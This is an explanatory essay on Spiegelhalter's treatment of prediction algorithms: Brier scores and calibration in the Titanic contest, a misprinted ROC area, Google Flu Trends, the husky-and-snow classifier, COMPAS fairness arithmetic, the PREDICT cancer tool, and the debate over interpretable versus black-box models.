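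Some of the overconfidence seems to arise when a model puts its confidence into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the models internally so that the two matched greatly reduced the calibration error. Training can also improve calibration, as it did across 16 sets of test questions in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The method estimates how confident a model should be from its repeated attempts at questions, teaches it to state that confidence, and then trains it further.

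### The results of the contest

Spiegelhalter compares his trees and regression with more complex algorithms on the 412 test passengers. A random forest builds many trees and takes a vote among their predictions. A neural network resembles layers of logistic regressions feeding into one another, and an averaged neural network combines several such networks. K-nearest-neighbour finds the most similar passengers in the training set and predicts from what happened to them. The main results are below, from best Brier score to worst.

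| Method | Brier score | Area under ROC curve | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tree | 0.139 | 0.819 | 80.6% |
| Averaged neural network | 0.142 | 0.837 | 79.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.146 | 0.824 | 78.9% |
| Random forest | 0.148 | 0.850 | 79.9% |
| Overgrown tree | 0.150 | 0.810 | 80.6% |
| K-nearest-neighbour | 0.180 | 0.812 | 77.4% |
| All women survive, no men do | 0.214 | 0.578 (misprint) | 78.6% |
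| Everyone has a 39% chance | 0.232 | 0.500 | 63.9% |

The rule about women and men is more accurate than k-nearest-neighbour and classifies one fewer passenger correctly than logistic regression. Its Brier score is much worse than either's because it treats every prediction as certain, so each mistake has the maximum squared error of 1. Giving each of the same predictions a 78.6% probability of being right would lower the rule's Brier score from 0.214 to 0.168.

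The simple tree has the best Brier score, 40% lower than the score for giving everyone the same 39% chance of surviving. Giving every survivor a 63% chance of surviving and everyone else a 63% chance of dying would produce the same score as the tree. The random forest has the best area under the ROC curve, so it was better at ranking passengers by their chance of surviving, but its Brier score is only fourth best in the table.

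In the slides for his 2018 talk, Spiegelhalter explains the gap using a check he published in 1986. If an algorithm's probabilities are right, a passenger with probability *p* should add *p*(1 − *p*) to the total on average. We can therefore calculate the expected Brier score from the probabilities alone, and an overconfident algorithm will do worse than that. The rounded training figures give an expected score of about 0.14 for the simple tree, almost exactly its actual score, and 0.238 for the 39% rule, which did slightly better at 0.232. The slides describe this rule as a bit cautious. The random forest and k-nearest-neighbour were very overconfident.

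This makes the random forest's loss less conclusive than it looks. Spiegelhalter tuned the complex algorithms to maximise the area under the ROC curve, not to improve the Brier score. An analyst could also pull the forest's probabilities towards the middle, using the training set to decide how far. This would keep the passengers in the same order, and so leave the area unchanged, but would probably improve the Brier score.

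### An impossible area

The printed area of 0.578 for the rule about women and men can't be right. A yes/no rule gives only two probabilities, 0 and 1, so its ROC curve has a single corner. If we count ties as half, the area is

(sensitivity + specificity)/2

About 36% of the test passengers survived, since predicting that everyone died is right for 63.9% of them. The rule's accuracy of 78.6% therefore has to satisfy

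0.361 × sensitivity + 0.639 × specificity = 0.786

The area is smallest, at 0.70, when specificity is 1 and sensitivity is 0.407. It is largest, at 0.83, when sensitivity is 1. The true figure must lie between these two, well above 0.578.

Spiegelhalter seems not to have corrected the 0.578. A blog page called *The Art of Statistics How to Learn From Data Pdf Download* (2022) reproduces his list of errata, slightly garbled. None of the dozens of entries mentions the 0.578, though one changes "large" families to "smaller" in the sentence about the 60% who survived. Spiegelhalter (2019) showed the same results in *Learning from Data*, a lecture the day before the book came out, but the slides don't include the areas, so there is no better figure there.

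The mistake makes the rule look almost useless at separating survivors from non-survivors, when it actually does this moderately well. The rule's poor Brier score still supports Spiegelhalter's point that accuracy is a crude measure.

### Did the simple tree really win?

The simple tree's Brier score of 0.139 is only 0.003 better than the averaged neural network's. In Chapter 10, on significance tests, Spiegelhalter asks whether chance could explain such a small lead.

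Both algorithms faced the same passengers, so Spiegelhalter compares them one passenger at a time. For each of the 412, he subtracts the network's squared error from the tree's. This removes much of the variation that comes from some passengers being hard for any algorithm to predict. The differences have a mean of −0.0027 and a standard deviation of 0.1028, so

standard error = 0.1028/√412 ≈ 0.005

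*t* = −0.0027/0.005 ≈ −0.54

The P-value is 0.59, which means that if the two algorithms were equally good, a gap at least this big in either direction would occur in 59% of test sets. This is no evidence that the tree is better, but it doesn't show that the two are equal. We would need about 5,800 test passengers, more than twice the number of people on the ship, for a difference of this size to reach the usual standard of significance.

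In the 2018 slides, Spiegelhalter used the bootstrap instead. He drew 412 passengers at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appeared several times and others not at all. He ranked the algorithms on this sample and repeated the process thousands of times. The simple tree came first in 63% of the samples, the averaged neural network in 23% and the random forest in 8%.

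The 63% is consistent with the P-value of 0.59, though it may sound more encouraging. With a *t* of −0.54, the tree should beat the averaged network in roughly 70% of such samples, and beating every other algorithm at once is a bit harder. The P-value measures how surprising the gap would be if the two algorithms were equally good, while the bootstrap measures how easily a different set of passengers could have changed the winner.

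Both methods also treat the finished algorithms as fixed. To find out whether simple trees in general do better than neural networks on data like these, an analyst would also have to resample the training set and rebuild every algorithm each time, according to the slides.

### Karl Dahl

Spiegelhalter also uses the Brier score to find the luckiest person on the *Titanic*. He averages each survivor's squared error over all the algorithms, and the highest average marks the most surprising survival. Karl Dahl had the highest average. He was a 45-year-old Norwegian-Australian joiner travelling alone in third class, and he had paid the same fare as Francis Somerton.

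The simple tree and the logistic regression can't distinguish the two men, so they give Dahl the same 16% and 13% as Somerton. Two other algorithms give Dahl no chance of survival and so incur the maximum penalty of 1. Spiegelhalter doesn't name them, but k-nearest-neighbour can easily produce a 0%, since all of a passenger's closest matches may have died. Given how many men titled "Mr" survived, 0% is far too confident.

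According to the book, Dahl dived into the freezing water and climbed into Lifeboat 15, although some people in it tried to push him back. Dahl told a different story in a May 1912 interview with a North Dakota newspaper, reproduced in Encyclopedia Titanica's *A Survivor of Titanic Disaster Visits Minot*. He said he was still on deck when the last boat on the starboard side stopped about 30 feet down because another boat was in its way. An officer told him to keep out, then let him try to reach it, and Dahl slid down a rope. One man in the boat wanted to throw him out, but Dahl replied that he had the officer's permission, and they let him stay.

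## Black-box algorithms, their failures and the case for readable models

No algorithm clearly won the *Titanic* contest, so Spiegelhalter looks for other reasons to choose between them. Winning algorithms in Kaggle contests tend to be very complex, because a tiny gain in performance can decide first place. He objects that the resulting black boxes take great effort to run and update, that users get no reasons for a prediction and no grounds for confidence in it, and that nobody can investigate the algorithms for hidden bias against particular groups. He concludes that once performance is "good enough", it may be reasonable to give up small further gains to keep an algorithm simple.

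His example of the first objection is Netflix's $1m prize for better predictions of how customers would rate films. The winning entry was so complicated that Netflix never used it. The details strengthen his case. The typical error of Netflix's own system was about 0.95 stars. Netflix adopted two algorithms from an interim winner that together cut the error to about 0.88, and in 2009 the final winners reached about 0.86 by blending hundreds of models. The two algorithms therefore supplied roughly three-quarters of the improvement, and Netflix's engineers decided that the rest wasn't worth the work.

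Spiegelhalter also lists four concerns about algorithms in general: lack of robustness when the world changes, neglect of chance variation, implicit bias and lack of transparency. He illustrates chance variation with American schemes that ranked teachers on one year's results from classes of fewer than thirty. A quarter of the teachers had ratings that changed by more than 40 points out of 100 from one year to the next.

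### Google Flu Trends

His example of poor robustness is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with official records of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that together best matched them.

Spiegelhalter says that Google Flu Trends performed well at first and began to over-predict dramatically in 2013. But it had already missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009. In *Science* in 2014, David Lazer and three colleagues reported that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

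One explanation in the book is that changes to the search engine may have led to more searches about flu. Google had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Lazer's team also suspected over-fitting, because the engineers had 50 million terms to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match. The engineers had to throw out searches about high-school basketball, which has the same season as flu.

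A forecast based only on the official figures, which arrived a couple of weeks late, had smaller errors than Google's. Combining the two reduced the errors further, so the searches contained useful information. Google's formula was a regression with a single input, the share of searches that used the chosen terms. Anyone could have followed the arithmetic, but Google never published the full list of terms.

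### Huskies, wolves and snow

To illustrate implicit bias, Spiegelhalter describes an algorithm that learned to tell huskies from German Shepherds. It was very effective until it failed on huskies kept as pets, because it had really been detecting snow in the background. His endnote leads to a University of California, Irvine article about a talk by the computer scientist Sameer Singh. In that article, the animals are huskies and wolves, and snow made the algorithm predict "wolf", so it would have classified a pet husky on a lawn correctly.

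The original paper, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), says the researchers trained a bad classifier intentionally. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and asked whether they trusted it. The article says one of Singh's students made the classifier in a few hours and it seemed to work at first, which makes the flaw sound like an honest mistake.

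Ten of the students trusted the algorithm. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had determined the prediction, only three did. The number who mentioned snow or background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. These explanations came from LIME, a method that makes many small changes to an input, records how the algorithm's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Spiegelhalter suggests doing something similar with online insurance, by systematically lying on the form and seeing how the quote changes.

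The same paper also describes a failure that was not staged. A classifier that separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was right for 94% of its test set but only 57% of a new collection of web pages on the same subjects. It had relied on clues such as authors' names and message headers. When the researchers removed many of these clues, accuracy fell to 89% on the test set but rose to 69% on the new pages, so an analyst who trusted the test set would have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, usually chose the better one after seeing explanations of the classifiers' predictions.

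One of Spiegelhalter's more serious examples is that a lender or insurer legally barred from using race as a predictor can still get much of the same information from postcodes.

### A secret score in court

COMPAS is a commercial product that scores an offender's risk of committing another crime, and American courts use it to guide decisions on probation and sentencing. Spiegelhalter objects that its maker, Northpointe, keeps secret how much weight each factor gets in the score. He adds that the company collects information on upbringing and criminal associates, so a person could get a worse score because of poverty.

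Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea deal of a year in prison, according to *The Debate about Algorithms*, from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications. The judge looked at his score from COMPAS, a secret algorithm, and gave him two years instead. Tim Brennan, one of COMPAS's creators, later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing.

In 2018 the developer, now called Equivant, replied to the complaint about background information. It said that most of the 137 questionnaire items help officials decide what support an offender needs, and that the risk score uses only six inputs. If so, the score depends on much less personal history than critics assumed, though outsiders still can't check the weights.

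A separate dispute concerned race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who reoffended | 72% | 52% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |

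ProPublica emphasised the last row, which shows that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher-risk. Northpointe replied that the second row was the fair comparison, because a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups.

Both sides had their sums right. If *p* is the proportion of a group who reoffend and *v* is the proportion of its higher-risk members who do,

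false-alarm rate = sensitivity × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

The false-alarm rate for black defendants is 0.72 × 0.51/0.49 × 0.37/0.63, or about 44%. For white defendants it is 0.52 × 0.39/0.61 × 0.41/0.59, or about 23%. If the reoffending rate *p* differs between two groups, an imperfect score can't have the same sensitivity, the same false-alarm rate and the same proportion *v* of flagged people who reoffend in both. Publishing the weights would not remove this conflict, though it would let a defendant check a score for mistakes.

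Complexity was not the main fault in any of these three cases. Google Flu Trends was a one-input regression, and the husky classifier was a logistic regression, although its inputs came from inside a neural network. Northpointe's guide describes its score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of a few items. Spiegelhalter expects demands for accountability to favour "rather old-fashioned" regression, but regression alone would not have prevented these problems. The algorithms also needed better data, continued checking or disclosure.

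### Predict, the book's good example

Spiegelhalter's example of a beneficial algorithm is Predict 2.1, which helps women choose further treatment after breast cancer surgery. His own centre at Cambridge worked on its website, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

The developers fitted a regression to the records of about 5,700 women, according to the book. They could not learn the effects of treatment from these records, which pose the same problem as Fenton's puzzle about two drugs, so they fixed those effects at values from large randomised trials and used the records to estimate everything else.

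The book's worked example is a woman of 65 with a 2 cm tumour that had spread to two lymph nodes.

| Treatment | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|
| Surgery alone | 64% |
| Plus hormone therapy | 70% |
| Plus chemotherapy | 76% |
| Plus trastuzumab (Herceptin) | 79% |
| Women of the same age without cancer | 87% |

We can roughly reproduce the first step. After surgery alone, her chance of not dying of the cancer is about 0.64/0.87 = 0.736. In the trials, hormone therapy multiplied the death rate from breast cancer by about 0.68. Multiplying a death rate by 0.68 raises the corresponding chance of survival to the power 0.68, so her overall chance becomes

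0.87 × 0.736^0.68 ≈ 0.71

which is within a point of the book's figure. The same treatment would do much less for a woman at low risk. If her chance of not dying of the cancer were already 95%, hormone therapy would raise it only to 96.6%.

Spiegelhalter reports that researchers checked Predict's discrimination and calibration on 27,000 other women. Predict's software is open source. The version he describes comes from *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostication and treatment benefit prediction model* (Candido Dos Reis, Wishart and colleagues, 2017), which revised the tool because the earlier version had underestimated deaths from breast cancer among women under 40.

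Predict then became outdated. The women in its training set were diagnosed between 1999 and 2003, and survival has improved since, so version 2.2 predicted too many deaths in England. A new version was released in spring 2024 that uses more recent data and also accounts for harms from treatment. The developers built it from 35,474 cases and tested it on about 133,000 more, where its predictions of breast cancer deaths were within 10% of the actual numbers. The old version had rated 10,053 women in the West Midlands as moderate or high risk. The new version rated 3,821 of them as low risk, and doctors in Cambridge usually advise women in that group not to have chemotherapy.

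The updated version of PREDICT was less accurate than the old one for women over 75. Vreven, Verheul and colleagues (2026) found this in *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*, which compared the two on 101,282 Dutch patients. The area under the ROC curve was 0.775 for version 3.1 and 0.768 for version 2.2. Version 3.1 overestimated ten-year survival by 1.9%, and version 2.2 underestimated it by 1.6%.

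### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

Spiegelhalter writes as if a simple model must give up some accuracy, even if only a little. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that readable models often lose none. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should build readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. For many problems, a large number of different models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is probably simple. Two of the book's examples fit this argument. In the *Titanic* contest, Spiegelhalter's four-question tree did about as well as an average of several neural networks. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched COMPAS's accuracy of about 65% with a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions.

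Rudin also distrusts explanations like LIME's. An explanation that agreed with the black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and we may not know when. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson go further and doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. They complain that most people who use machine learning don't even try to build a readable alternative.

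Official advice has been closer to Spiegelhalter's view. The UK Statistics Authority's *Transparency and explainability* warns that a more transparent model may be less accurate, and treats explainability as a sliding scale.

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin when the data come in tables. Much of the evidence concerns the explainable boosting machine, a method from Microsoft Research. It adds up a score, as Spiegelhalter's regression did for Somerton, but each feature contributes through a curve instead of a fixed amount:

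log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

An analyst can draw each curve and see, for example, how predicted risk changes with age. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) rates the model's accuracy as comparable to that of random forests and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees.

A newer rival is the tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It can take a new training set as input and predict new cases without further training. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared several methods on survey data about heart disease. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, where 1 is perfect, and the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to ignore differences smaller than 0.005. Scoring 88,413 people took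 the readable model a tenth of a second and TabICL about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. As the title indicates, the choice of model affected reported accuracy less than target leakage did, which occurs when an input gives away the answer.

Some readable models do less well. *XNNTab* (2025) introduced a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat other interpretable models on nearly all the data sets tested. The network matched XGBoost on two of them and fell slightly behind on another. An analyst who tries only a short decision tree or a plain regression may therefore miss a more accurate readable model.

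Foundation models may also become easier to interpret. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) favours explanations based on similar past cases, which suit doctors and lawyers because they already reason this way. K-nearest-neighbour is the classic method of this kind, though it did badly at predicting who survived the *Titanic*.

Readable models are harder to build for images and language, because a single pixel doesn't mean anything to a person the way a column for age or class of travel does. The husky classifier was a logistic regression, but reading its coefficients would not have revealed that it relied on snow. *Why Should I Trust You?* also points out that a score with five to ten features is no use for text. A contest on 1,309 passengers with a handful of features each is a poor guide to image and language tasks.

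In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended the use of black boxes in medicine, arguing that careful evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has a long history of convincing explanations for treatments that turned out to be useless. On this view, a hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate black box may harm patients for the sake of a feeling of understanding.

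London's argument is strongest when the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the algorithm. The classifier of religious posts tested very well but failed on new pages, and explanations helped people notice the problem. There is little reason to risk such a failure when a readable model performs equally well, as it often does on tabular data. London has the better case when the readable model performs clearly worse, provided that somebody keeps testing the black box in use.

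### Intelligent transparency and testing in four phases

In chapter 13, Spiegelhalter borrows the idea of "intelligent transparency" from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. People should be able to get at information (accessible), understand it (intelligible), check it (assessable) and use it for their own needs (useable), so releasing masses of data is not enough. In his 2018 slides, he contrasts transparency with interpretability using the overgrown *Titanic* tree, whose eleven questions are all visible but hard to make sense of. Predict has five levels of explanation for different audiences: a short verbal summary, charts and numbers that respond to changes in treatment, a description of the methods, the mathematics and the code.

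Spiegelhalter (2020), in *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, separates claims about an algorithm, such as "This tree is 81% accurate", from claims made by it, such as Somerton's 13% chance of survival. He proposes four phases of testing, modelled on those for drugs, to establish whether either kind deserves trust. He had presented the same scheme in the 2018 slides, crediting a 1994 paper.

| Phase | Drugs | Algorithms |
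|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety in a few people | Performance on test cases |
| 2 | Signs of benefit in selected patients | Comparison with human experts, and user testing |
| 3 | Randomised trials against existing treatment | Controlled trials of the effect in practice |
| 4 | Monitoring for long-term side effects | Monitoring for problems in routine use |

The *Titanic* contest covers only phase 1. In phase 2, the human experts may be unreliable too. When researchers evaluated Mycin, a 1970s medical program, judges found more than 30% of the program's decisions unacceptable, and more than 30% of the doctors' decisions as well.

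Phase 3 can produce bigger surprises. Spiegelhalter's example is a trial of a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, which lasted 29 months and covered more than 5,000 patients. Researchers randomly assigned 40 junior doctors to work as usual, to fill in a structured form, or to use the form with the computer, in some cases with feedback on their performance. The program was clumsy and only 64% accurate, and fewer than half of its confident diagnoses of appendicitis were right. It very rarely corrected a doctor's mistake. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, admissions and operations fell by more than 45%. The forms and the computer had encouraged junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis, and the doctors recognised more of these harmless cases.

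*Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI* warns that a system that succeeds in a trial at one hospital can fail at another because patients, staff or working habits differ. Phase 4 is meant to catch such failures, as well as slower ones like the growth in Predict's errors as treatment improved.
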